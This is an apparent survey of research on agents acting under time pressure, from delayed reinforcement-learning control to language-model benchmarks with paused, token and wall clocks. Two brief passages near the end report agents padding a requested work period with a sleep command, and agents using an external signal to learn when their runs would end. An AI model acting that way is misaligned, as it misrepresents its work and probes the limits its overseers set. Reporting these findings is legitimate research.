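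*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) measured how much harder delay makes six Atari games for agents that receive the full list of pending actions. The delay ranged from zero to a third of a second. Scores fell significantly with longer delays in five of the games and were mixed in Ms. Pacman. Giving agents the list therefore satisfies the Markov assumption but does not restore the performance lost to delay.

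Their remedy is to add a second neural network that learns how each action changes the state. Starting from the old observation, it applies the pending actions one by one and gives the policy an estimate of the state in which its new action will take effect. For the car, it would estimate a position about 2 metres further on, corrected for any braking already ordered. In the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, agents that predicted across the whole delay clearly beat agents that predicted across half of it or not at all. But prediction also takes time, and with nine steps to predict, the program could no longer keep up with the game.

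### What slow computation costs

Larger neural networks can represent better policies but take longer to compute an action, and a turn-based simulator shows only the benefit. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, calculated the cost as *regret*, the reward an agent misses compared with an ideal policy that acts at every step of the environment without delay. They divide it into three parts:

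total regret = regret from learning + regret from inaction + regret from delay

Regret from learning comes from the mistakes an agent makes while exploring, and it exists in turn-based environments too. Regret from inaction comes from the steps that the default action controls. If the environment advances every τ_M seconds and the agent acts every τ_I seconds, the default action controls this share of the steps:

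1 − τ_M / τ_I

One of their networks, with 100 million parameters, produced one action every 70 frames in a Game Boy game running at about 60 frames per second. The game therefore used the default action, pressing nothing, for 69 out of every 70 frames. Further training cannot fix this problem if the network stays as slow.

Regret from delay depends on how predictable the environment is. In the worst case, the loss per action is at least proportional to

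1 − pⁿ

where n is the number of environment steps that pass during the computation. To find p, one takes the least predictable situation in the environment and asks how probable its most likely next state is. In a fully predictable environment p is 1 and the loss is zero, however slow the network. If p is 0.99, the expression is about 0.05 for a delay of 5 steps and about 0.5 for a delay of 70.

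Riemer and colleagues eliminate inaction by running many copies of the network at staggered times. If 70 copies start one frame apart, one finishes in every frame, and the agent acts continuously. Each action is still based on a screen more than a second old. The number of copies needed is the computation time divided by the frame length, and their measurements confirmed that it grows in proportion to computation time. The copies also cannot use the enlarged state described above, because when one copy starts computing, the others have not finished computing the actions that the game will apply before its own.

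Staggering helped most with large networks. In Pokémon Blue, an agent with 100 million parameters won battles and caught Pokémon faster with staggered copies than with a single one. Its progress per button press did not differ measurably, so the gain came from pressing more buttons. An agent that does nothing in Pokémon loses only time, because the game does not advance until the player acts. In Tetris the pieces keep falling, and single-copy agents with a million parameters or more did no better than random play. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with the delay of a billion-parameter network. In the Atari game Krull, events were predictable enough for agents to exceed the human score despite long delays. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, they struggled to stay at human level.

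These results are better evidence about delay than about large networks, because for Tetris and Atari, Riemer and colleagues measured how slow each large network would be and then imposed that delay on a small one. In Atari, the delay for a billion-parameter network is 599 frames, or about ten seconds. Play in Pokémon and Tetris also stayed well below human level, and the researchers expect more skilled play to suffer more from such delays. The method needs a lot of hardware, since each copy of the network ran on its own processor core and the largest network would need about 600 cores.

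### Faster paths through the network

Another approach is to run the layers of a single network in parallel. Normally the first layer sits idle while later layers finish computing an action. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) let the first layer start on the next observation immediately. If a network has three layers and each takes one environment step, it now produces an action at every step instead of every third. But each observation still passes through all three layers, so each action is based on an observation three steps old.

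To shorten this delay, Anokin and colleagues added *skip connections*, links that bypass some layers. The newest observation passes through one layer and reaches the output after one step, while older observations pass through more layers and get more refined processing. In the formula for regret from delay, the exponent falls from the computation time of the whole network to that of one layer. The policy also receives its recent actions as input, for the same reason that Ramstedt and Pal added the pending action to the state.

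The best versions averaged 79 percent of the score of an agent without delay on four simulated walking tasks, 96 percent on two small mazes and 52 percent on six simplified Atari games. Results varied widely among the walking tasks. A one-legged hopper scored no lower than it did without delay, even when each layer took four steps, but the two-legged Half-Cheetah scored about 7,900, compared with 11,700 without delay. Anokin and colleagues then trained the delayed network to imitate an undelayed Half-Cheetah policy that scored 11,000, and it reached only about 7,600. This suggests that the short paths were too simple for the task and that a better training algorithm would not have closed the gap.

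It is unclear how much time the method would save in practice. It raised the speed of a 100-layer network on a graphics card by 350 percent, but the trained policies had at most five layers. On an ordinary processor the gain was only 6 percent for ten layers and close to zero for more than twenty. The experiments also assumed that each layer always takes the same time.

When the environment is extremely fast, a tiny network may be the only option. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues, 2024) describes using reinforcement learning to damp sideways oscillations of an electron beam, which repeat about 700,000 times a second. The policy has eight inputs and a single layer of sixteen neurons. It runs on a special-purpose chip, and the whole loop from measurement to action takes 2.8 microseconds.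 After every 2,048 actions, an ordinary computer in the control room updates the policy from the recorded data and sends the new version back. The policy performed about as well as the accelerator's commercial feedback system. Training needed no simulator, because at this speed the real machine produces data quickly enough.

### Choosing how long to think

In all of these methods, the designer's choice of network and hardware determines the delay. An agent that plans ahead can instead choose its own delay. Planning longer usually gives a better action but delays it. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, the *gating policy*, to decide before each planned action how long to plan. Language models that reason in text face a similar choice about how long to reason, measured in tokens instead of frames.

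Their planner is modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how good each position is. Muppidi and colleagues trained the planner, then froze it, so the gating policy learned only how to use it.

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gating policy chooses a budget of one to four frames, and the planner runs 32 simulated continuations per frame. With a budget of four, the planner's network supplies the first three actions without any search, each in about 2 milliseconds, and the search supplies the fourth. The planner includes the first three actions in its simulations, so it plans from the position the game will have reached. This serves the same purpose as the prediction network of Firoiu and colleagues, but uses a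 perfect simulator of the game instead of a learned one.

In the other two games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same while a player chooses a move, but the player's clock runs down. The gating policy chooses how many continuations to simulate from four options, and a player whose clock has run out must continue without search. The table compares the gating policy with the best fixed budget in each game. The scores for Hex and Go are averages from head-to-head games, where 0.5 means an even result.

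| Game | Best fixed budget | Score with that budget | Score with gating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 continuations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 continuations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gain was 65 percent in Tetris and about 10 percent in Pac-Man and Snake. Every budget allows 32 continuations per frame, so the gating policy's gains in these three games did not come from more computation. In Tetris it learned to react quickly on nearly empty boards and plan longer on crowded ones, where exact placement is valuable. In Pac-Man it learned to plan longest when the ghosts were far away and react at once when one was close, because a ghost may catch Pac-Man before the plan is ready.

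The simulator paused during the search while the gating policy was training, so Muppidi and colleagues also tested the policy in real time. They ran Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake on one graphics card and the planner on another, without retraining. At 9 frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. At higher speeds, the result depended on the hardware. In Tetris at 12 frames per second, the planner missed 0.014 percent of its deadlines on an H100, a fast data-centre card, and 51 percent on the slower A40. In Pac-Man at the same speed, even the H100 missed about 4 percent. Video games commonly run much faster, at 60 frames per second. The method also needs a perfect simulator for planning, which a robot in the real world does not have.

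### Reaction delays in game-playing agents

Researchers have also added delay on purpose, to make contests between humans and machines fairer. People need about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. A program connected directly to a game can respond within a frame or two, so a win may reflect fast reactions as well as good tactics.

The agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) outplayed professionals at Super Smash Bros. Melee, but they reacted within 33 milliseconds, which was critics' main objection. Agents trained with a delay of 2 or 4 frames remained fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply with 6 to 10 frames (100 to 167 milliseconds). Even a 10-frame delay is shorter than most people's reaction time.

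Firoiu and colleagues later tested their predicting agents against Professor Pro, then the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. With a delay of about 200 milliseconds, which they consider the fastest plausible human reaction time, the predicting agent won three of eight games. At about 233 milliseconds, it won two of seven. An agent without prediction lost all six of its games at the shorter delay, although it had trained for seven days and the predicting agent for three. These samples are small.

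OpenAI Five, which defeated the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, played with a built-in delay. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it acted on every fourth frame and based each action on the previous observation. At the game's 30 frames per second, its reaction time averaged roughly 0.2 seconds, close to a human's. Its victories are therefore harder to attribute to reaction speed than those of the early Smash Bros. agents.

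Fast reactions are only one physical advantage a program can have. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, drew complaints in 2019 about bursts of very fast and precise clicking, and DeepMind limited how often a later version could act. Firoiu and colleagues note that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute, while an agent that acts on every second frame of a 60 Hz game takes 1,800. A reaction delay does not reduce that number, because the agent acts just as often, only later.

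## Language models that must act while the world moves

A language model writes its reasoning, and then its action, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the more it writes, the later it acts. Most of the policies described so far take about the same time over every action, but a language model can spend a second on one decision and a minute on the next. Most training environments pause while the model writes, so training in them does not teach it when to be quick.

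### Why training environments stand still

Developers train language-model agents mainly on code, mathematics and computer use, as Schneider, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026). Most of these tasks involve things that do not change by themselves however long the model takes, such as equations, program files and the buttons on most web pages. Leaving time out of the tasks is also convenient, because a slow or busy computer then cannot change the outcome of an attempt.

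The reward usually depends only on the result, such as whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Suppose 10,000 more tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 81 percent. Training then favours the longer reasoning, even though the extra tokens take more than two and a half minutes at 64 tokens a second. A discount factor applied per action doesn't change this, because an action counts as one step however much reasoning precedes it. Developers cap response length, but they usually set the same cap for urgent and non-urgent tasks.

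This rewards a habit of thinking at length without penalty. In *SETA* (2026), reinforcement learning in a simulated computer terminal made an agent write more per turn as training went on. At first it ran commands immediately and kept repeating its errors, but later it reasoned before running them. This was an improvement, as the trained agent completed a web-server task that the untrained versions failed. The habit becomes a problem only when the environment changes while the agent is reasoning.

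Standard tests rarely reveal the problem because they make what *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan et al., 2025) calls the "frozen world" assumption. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) compares benchmarks and reports that the environments in WebArena and OSWorld, two well-known tests of web and computer use, change only after the model has responded.

### Paused, wall-clock and token clocks

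To measure what thinking costs, researchers run the same task under different clocks. A *paused clock* stops the environment while the model generates its response. A *wall clock* lets the environment run for as long as the response really takes, including delays in the network and on the provider's servers. A *token clock* moves the environment forward by a fixed amount for every token the model generates. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, define its delay as

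Δt = n/κ

where n is the number of tokens the model generates between receiving an observation and committing to an action, and κ is the number of tokens that count as one simulated second. Their main experiments set κ to 64, which is broadly in line with the speed at which models generate text in practice.

One of the tasks is Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, with a limit of 10 seconds per move. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running on the wall clock, noted the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates. It ran out of time on its first move, which took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds, or about 120 tokens a second. On the token clock, which counts 64 tokens as one second, the same move would have taken about 23.5 seconds. The 10-second limit allows about 1,200 tokens on the wall clock at that speed, and 640 on the token clock.

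The paused clock shows whether a model can do the task at all, while the wall clock shows whether it can do it in time on a particular company's servers on a particular day. The token clock removes the influence of the servers, but it assumes every token takes the same time, although large models usually need longer for each one. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warns that comparing different models on a token clock may be unfair for these reasons. The token clock is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same model.

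### Realtime-Bench

Realtime-Bench has 50 tasks in which a late action can cause failure, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In one game, it has to steer a moving snake to five apples. The environment produces a screenshot every second and a list of the on-screen elements the agent can use. An agent that is still generating a response misses the screenshots produced in the meantime and gets the latest one when it finishes.

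Tang and colleagues tested 12 models in real time, running each three times. Seven were general-purpose models, three were streaming models, which companies build for live conversation, and two were decision models, which pick from a list of options instead of writing text. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44 percent of tasks in its best run. It succeeded in all three attempts at only 36 percent of tasks, and took about four seconds per decision.

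Faster models did not do better. Jev 1.13, a decision model, took less than half a second per decision but completed only 12 percent of tasks on average. Jev cannot process images and did not attempt the games, which the average appears to count as failures. On the web tasks alone, it would score about 20 percent.

For six of the models, Tang and colleagues compared all three clocks at low and high *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The table gives the success rates for two of these models.

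| Clock | Claude Opus 5, low effort | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 62% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Token (64 per second) | 44% | 30% | 54% | 34% |
| Wall | 18% | 14% | 28% | 24% |

With the clock paused, more reasoning helped all six models. On the token clock, it hurt both models in the table but helped Kimi K3, which rose from 24 to 36 percent. Tang and colleagues also call the effect on the wall clock mixed, citing Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's rise from 6 to 8 percent. But those figures match only its first run, and its average over three runs fell from 13.3 to 10.7 percent. Of the nine models run on the wall clock at both effort settings, six did worse on average with high effort, and the other three gained at most 1.3 percentage points.

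Even with the clock paused, these two models failed at least 30 percent of the tasks. Some of those failures may come from the test itself. The paused environment still advances one second after each action, so an obstacle can appear and hit the player between two screenshots.

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people, and five of them attempted each task. People succeeded in 72 percent of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7 percent for the best model. On the web tasks, they succeeded in only 7.3 percent of attempts, compared with 52.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Over all 50 tasks, people's success rate works out to about 33 percent, which is lower than the best model's.

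People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, which is consistent with the result for games. Tang and colleagues suggest that people did badly on the web tasks because they needed time to understand unfamiliar rules, but participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. More than nine in ten attempts by people failed, so the deadlines are probably much tighter than those of ordinary web use.

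To find out why models failed, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra review the recordings and assign one main cause to each failure. It labelled 2,326 failures on the wall clock and attributed 41 percent to poor handling of time:

- In 19 percent, the model reasoned for too long, as in the Gomoku game.
- In 13 percent, it acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to the right, but waited a second and crashed.
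- In 9 percent, it missed a change. GPT-5.6 Sol had closed bookings for a cancelled cruise, but an update reopened them, and it moved on without closing them again.

The true share of time-related failures could be higher, because another 20.6 percent of failures were unfinished attempts, including some that the model could not finish because the servers were slow. Most of the other failures, such as clicking in the wrong place or misreading the task, had little to do with time.

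### Deadlines of a few minutes

Slow responses also matter when deadlines are longer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the agent has to message colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Simulated time keeps running while the model generates its response, except in "instant" mode, where generation takes no simulated time.

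On the time-critical tasks, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort succeeded in 0 percent of attempts in the normal mode and 34.4 percent in the instant mode. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Both models are from 2025, the year *ARE* introduced Gaia2, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

As GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from minimal to low to high, its success rate rose from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2 percent on tasks that require long series of actions, but fell from 5.2 to 2.3 to 0 percent on time-critical tasks. The extra reasoning helped when time was plentiful but made the agent miss deadlines when it was not. Some failures also occurred because the program that ran the agent allowed only one action at a time, even when a task required several at once.

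### Combining a slow model with a fast one

Pan and colleagues compared a slow and a fast model on six types of game in their benchmark RealtimeBench, which is separate from that of Tang and colleagues. The slow model, GPT-6.1 Sol, took about 19 seconds per response and the fast one, Jev, about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 43.9 points out of 100 and Jev 28.3. With the games running, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.5 and Jev 13.5. In Snake, the snake moves every two-thirds of a second, or about 21 times during a typical GPT-6.1 Sol response.

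The slow model can teach the fast one between games. GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failed games, tried alternatives in paused copies of them and wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then played alone with these instructions. Two rounds of this raised its average score from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game. The method requires the teacher to pause and restore the environment, which is not possible in the real world.

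Wen and colleagues instead run both models at the same time. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games, which involve crossing a road, steering a snake, and cooking with a partner. It uses the real-time loop described in the previous section, including the default action, but measures the length of each step in tokens, from 32,000 down to 4,000.

The first tests used two simple agents. A *reactive* agent, based on the language model DeepSeek V3, responds within every step but has little time to reason. A *planning* agent, based on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out several actions in a row. In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself. The planning agent recognised the trap, but the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, so the plan was out of date by the time it was finished.

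The combined agent, AgileThinker, has two threads. The planning thread reasons continuously about a game state that may be several steps old. Near the end of each step, the reactive thread reads the latest state and whatever the planning thread has written so far, including unfinished reasoning, and chooses an action. The designer decides how much of each step to reserve for the reactive thread. If it gets too little time, it cannot make use of the plan, and if it gets too much, it finishes early and misses useful reasoning that the planning thread is still producing. AgileThinker worked best with about 5,000 tokens reserved for the reactive thread in the road game and 2,000 in the other two.

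When the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. When the games became harder, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50. Part of AgileThinker's advantage may come from more computation, because it runs two models in parallel. It also requires access to the planning model's reasoning as the model writes it, which many companies do not provide.

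AgileThinker also beat both simple agents in a wall-clock test, but the games advanced only once every six minutes. DeepSeek's models needed about 0.047 seconds per token, so generating 8,000 tokens took more than six minutes. The results show that combining quick and slow reasoning helps when thinking takes about as long as a step of the game, but not that such an agent could react fast enough to cross a real road.

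### Telling a model to hurry

A simpler remedy would be to tell the model to think less, or to cut off its reasoning. Wu and colleagues tried both on open models by interrupting them partway through mathematics and programming problems. When asked to answer faster, most of the models wrote less and did about as well on easy problems. On hard ones, some stopped reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent.

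When their reasoning was cut off, some models continued it inside the final answer, for example in code comments, which made the answer up to ten times as long. Interrupting a model early in its reasoning would therefore save less time than it seems to.

The models also had trouble with new information. When Wu and colleagues corrected a detail of the problem partway through, models often questioned the correction and went on solving the old problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. Adding a short passage written as if the model itself had verified the correction solved this on two sets of easier mathematics problems, but only partly on harder ones. An agent in a moving environment receives such corrections constantly, because every new observation can make part of its reasoning obsolete.

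### Training in real time

The tests so far show that language models do badly when time passes, but not that turn-based training is the cause. The best evidence that it is comes from Schneider and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, with and without time pressure. The model played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road full of cars, and Snake. Each game had three versions for training and a fourth that the model saw only in the final test.

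All tests used a token clock. The game advanced every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens, and nothing slowed down if the agent had not finished. At 64 tokens a second, 50 tokens last about 0.8 seconds. The turn-based agent trained in paused versions of the games. The real-time agent's training differed in three ways:

- It practised in games that kept moving while it reasoned, so a slow decision could cost it the game.
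- New observations entered its context as soon as the game produced them, even in the middle of its reasoning. Otherwise an agent sees a new state only after it has acted, and may finish a long argument about cars that have already moved.
- The time pressure rose gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens per update of the game and reduced this every 40 training steps. To reach 50 tokens after 640 training steps, the interval has to shrink by about a fifth each time.

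The next table shows what each change contributed in Snake. Each row adds one change to those above it, and the numbers are average rewards, with 1 as the maximum.

| Training | Familiar versions, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New version, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + moving games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
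| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in moving games made the largest difference at high pressure, raising the reward at 50 tokens from 0.02 to 0.55. New observations during reasoning helped most at 200 tokens, perhaps because an agent with less time has little chance to reconsider. Gradual pressure helped a lot on the familiar versions but added only 0.03 on the new version at 50 tokens. Each average covers eight attempts at each of 256 game set-ups. Schneider and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

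Between 400 and 50 tokens, the turn-based agent lost at least 97 percent of its reward on every task. The agent with all three changes lost 18 percent on the familiar versions and 31 percent on the new ones.

The agents' failures point to the same cause. In the new version of Frogger, the turn-based agent never made a wrong move, but at 50 tokens it lost every game because a car hit the frog while the agent was still reasoning. Another agent, which had a fixed limit on its reasoning and always acted before the next update, lost 76 percent of its games at 50 tokens through bad moves. The agent with all three changes won 69 percent.

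On the new versions, an AgileThinker built on the turn-based model averaged 18 percent of the maximum reward over all four speeds, compared with 83 percent for the agent that trained in real time. However, these speeds allowed AgileThinker at most 400 tokens per step, and Wen and colleagues had designed it for thousands.

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on ordinary exam problems with a deadline. They first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to imitate solutions that kept to a time limit. They then trained one version with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers without a time limit, and another with reinforcement learning that gave no reward for late answers. Each model was tested with three-quarters of the usual time. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model finished on time in 46.7 percent of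 cases before reinforcement learning. This fell to 33.3 percent after training without a time limit and rose to 53.3 percent after training with one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems to have undone some of what the model had learned about deadlines. But the percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, which would make the fall about four problems. On a set of science questions, the fall was only two percentage points.

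Schneider and colleagues also used only one small model and two simple games with a handful of possible moves. Gradually increasing time pressure requires controlling the speed of the environment, which nobody can do in the physical world. Each real-time agent also appears to have finished training at the same speed at which it was later tested. The results show that a model can learn to act in time at a given speed, but not that one model can adjust to any speed.

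### Training or slow serving?

The delay before an action is roughly

delay = overhead + n × time per token

where n is again the number of tokens. The overhead includes the network, waiting for a free server and processing the latest screenshot. Training mainly changes n, while faster hardware and smaller models reduce the overhead and the time per token.

The Realtime-Bench results roughly separate the loss caused by long reasoning from the loss caused by slow serving. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 lost 56 percentage points between the paused clock and the wall clock, and 40 of those were already lost on the token clock, where server speed has no effect. With low effort it lost 44 points, only 18 of them on the token clock. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the token clock accounts for 36 of 46 points with high effort and 6 of 32 with low effort. Most of the loss therefore seems to come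 from long reasoning at high effort and from slow serving at low effort.

This division depends on the choice of 64 tokens a second. With low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30 percent of tasks at 32 tokens a second, 44 percent at 64 and 56 percent at 128. Kimi K3 rose from 24 to 58 percent when the rate doubled from 64 to 128, almost reaching its paused score of 60 percent. Faster generation would therefore also recover much of the loss attributed to long reasoning under the token clock.

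Some of the performance that models lose on the token clock is not caused by their training, because a model has to write some tokens to state its action, and hard decisions need some reasoning. The experiment with Frogger and Snake separates the causes better, because its agents started from the same model and faced the same token clock. Most of the deficit in that experiment came from how the agents had been trained. The same training would probably help larger models too, but no one knows by how much, since none of these studies trained a frontier model in real time.

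But training cannot remove the remaining delay. Even at low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 took 3.7 seconds of wall-clock time per decision, more than four times the average interval between people's actions in the games.

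## Whether language-model agents can tell how much time has passed

An agent needs to know the time to hurry, wait or check back later, but a language model has no clock. It receives a sequence of tokens, so it cannot tell whether two messages were sent a second or a week apart unless a program adds timestamps or gives it a tool for checking the time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that a model also cannot observe its own speed. By his estimate, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, 8 seconds over a network connection and 20 seconds on a home computer.

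### Tokens as a clock

A model could still estimate time from the amount of text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this idea the token-time hypothesis and write the conversion as

T_wall = T_tok × V

where T_wall is the time that has passed, T_tok is the number of tokens and V is the number of seconds per token. If V is 0.02, then 3,000 tokens take a minute. The token clock in Realtime-Bench imposes the same conversion on the environment, with V fixed at 1/64 of a second.

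V is fairly stable for the model's own output as long as the hardware stays the same. It has no stable value for a user's input, because a user may spend ten minutes on a short sentence or paste in a long document in a second. So even if the hypothesis is right, a model can estimate how long its own writing took but not how much time passed between messages.

Wang and colleagues tested open models in three ways. First, six models judged which of two chatbot answers had taken longer to generate. They were right in 67 to 92 percent of cases, and in 93 to 100 percent when also given the token counts. Second, telling the models that the user was in a hurry shortened their answers by 5 to 11 percent on average, depending on the question set, with little or no loss of accuracy. Third, four models had to find a bomb on a grid before a countdown ended, and their reasoning used up the time. Two of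 them clearly wrote less per step as time ran out.

These results are good evidence that models associate longer text with longer durations, but weak evidence that they keep track of time. The prompt in the first test said that one model had written both answers at a constant speed, so a model could answer correctly by picking the longer text. The bomb task displayed the remaining seconds at every step, so models didn't have to track the time themselves. Wang and colleagues also note that models may shorten their answers simply because "quick" and "brief" have similar meanings.

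Garikaparthi's experiments are a harder test because the models had to estimate real durations. Before starting a task, GPT-5 typically predicted about six times the actual duration and GPT-4o nearly four times. Two small open models' estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual durations. GPT-4o was also inaccurate after finishing, guessing 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8 seconds and 30 seconds for longer jobs that had taken ten minutes. It could see its finished text, so it either used the wrong value of V or used none.

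### Working for a requested time

Newer models do better when they can look at a clock, though not all of them do. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three skills on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks: working for a requested time, forecasting how long a task will take, and estimating afterwards how long it took. Each model ran in a *harness*, the program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools. Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex.

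For the first skill, the prompt asked the agent to work for a full period of between one minute and 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, and the longest request was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check the time and decided for themselves when to stop, up to a hidden cutoff. The typical deviation is

deviation = exp( average of |ln(T / T_req)| )

where T is the actual runtime and T_req the requested one. Working twice as long as requested and half as long both count as a deviation of 2, and a perfect score is 1.

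| Agent | Typical deviation | Within 5% of the request | Too short | Too long | Increase in runtime for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.9× | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8× | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.2× | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1× |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time the prompt requested. It ran over on 79 percent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 percent of the longest. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the prompt asked for 10, 40 and 150 minutes respectively.

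Fable also seemed to lose track of time before it first checked the clock. In one run, it was told to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes, checked the clock, started counting from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. At its usual speed of about 80 tokens a second, Fable generates roughly 48,000 tokens in ten minutes, so even a rough estimate based on its token count should have shown that it was well past 75 seconds.

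Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether the harness was responsible by running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable's deviation barely changed, from 3.1 to 3.0, and Astra's rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Most of the difference therefore comes from the model. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of Astra's increase.

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. Extra time often helped little, since scores on nearly two-thirds of the tasks were the same for the longest requested time as for the shortest.

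### Forecasting and looking back

Astra's advantage largely disappeared when the agents had to forecast how long they would take. An agent can work for a requested time mainly by checking a clock, but to forecast its runtime it must know how fast it works. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents. When no duration was requested, the median runtime was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Their forecasts were typically off by factors of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.8, respectively.

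Agents could easily estimate how long a finished task had taken when the session record contained clues, such as a command's running time or a file's date. Every transcript the researchers examined contained some. With these clues, Sol's estimates for 23 finished tasks were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed them, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra.

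However, the comparison removed the models' private reasoning as well as the clock readings. Ten of the 23 tasks were science questions, where reasoning probably took most of the time, so removing it left little to judge by. Without those questions, the errors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The agents could therefore make a rough estimate from the visible work alone, as the token-time hypothesis predicts, but their precise estimates depended on written clock readings.

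Many agents searched their own transcripts for such readings. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite a public investigation from September 2026, which reported that agents that appeared to come from internal OpenAI runs used an external "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end. An agent that can keep time is easier to direct, but it can also use that ability to study the limits on its own run.

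### Negotiating against a deadline

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) studied negotiations between two copies of the chat version of GPT-5.1. One played a manager and the other a job candidate, and they had four, five or six minutes to agree on matters such as salary and holidays. The agents had no clock, but they knew most of what they needed to convert words into elapsed time. The prompt explained that each message used up time as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute. At that rate, 0.4 seconds per word, a typical message of 93 words took about 37 seconds.

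When the agents learned only the total time at the start, they reached a deal in 4 percent of 300 negotiations. When each message also showed the remaining seconds, they reached a deal in 32 percent. Their offers were almost equally good in both conditions, but they accepted far more of them with the countdown. They reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of cases when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, so they knew how to negotiate.

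Failure to track time is only part of the explanation, because a reminder to act urgently worked even better than the countdown, though it contained no numbers. The agents may have known that time was short but not changed their strategy. In a later test, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal.

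| Model | Total time only | Told to track time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (chat version) | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
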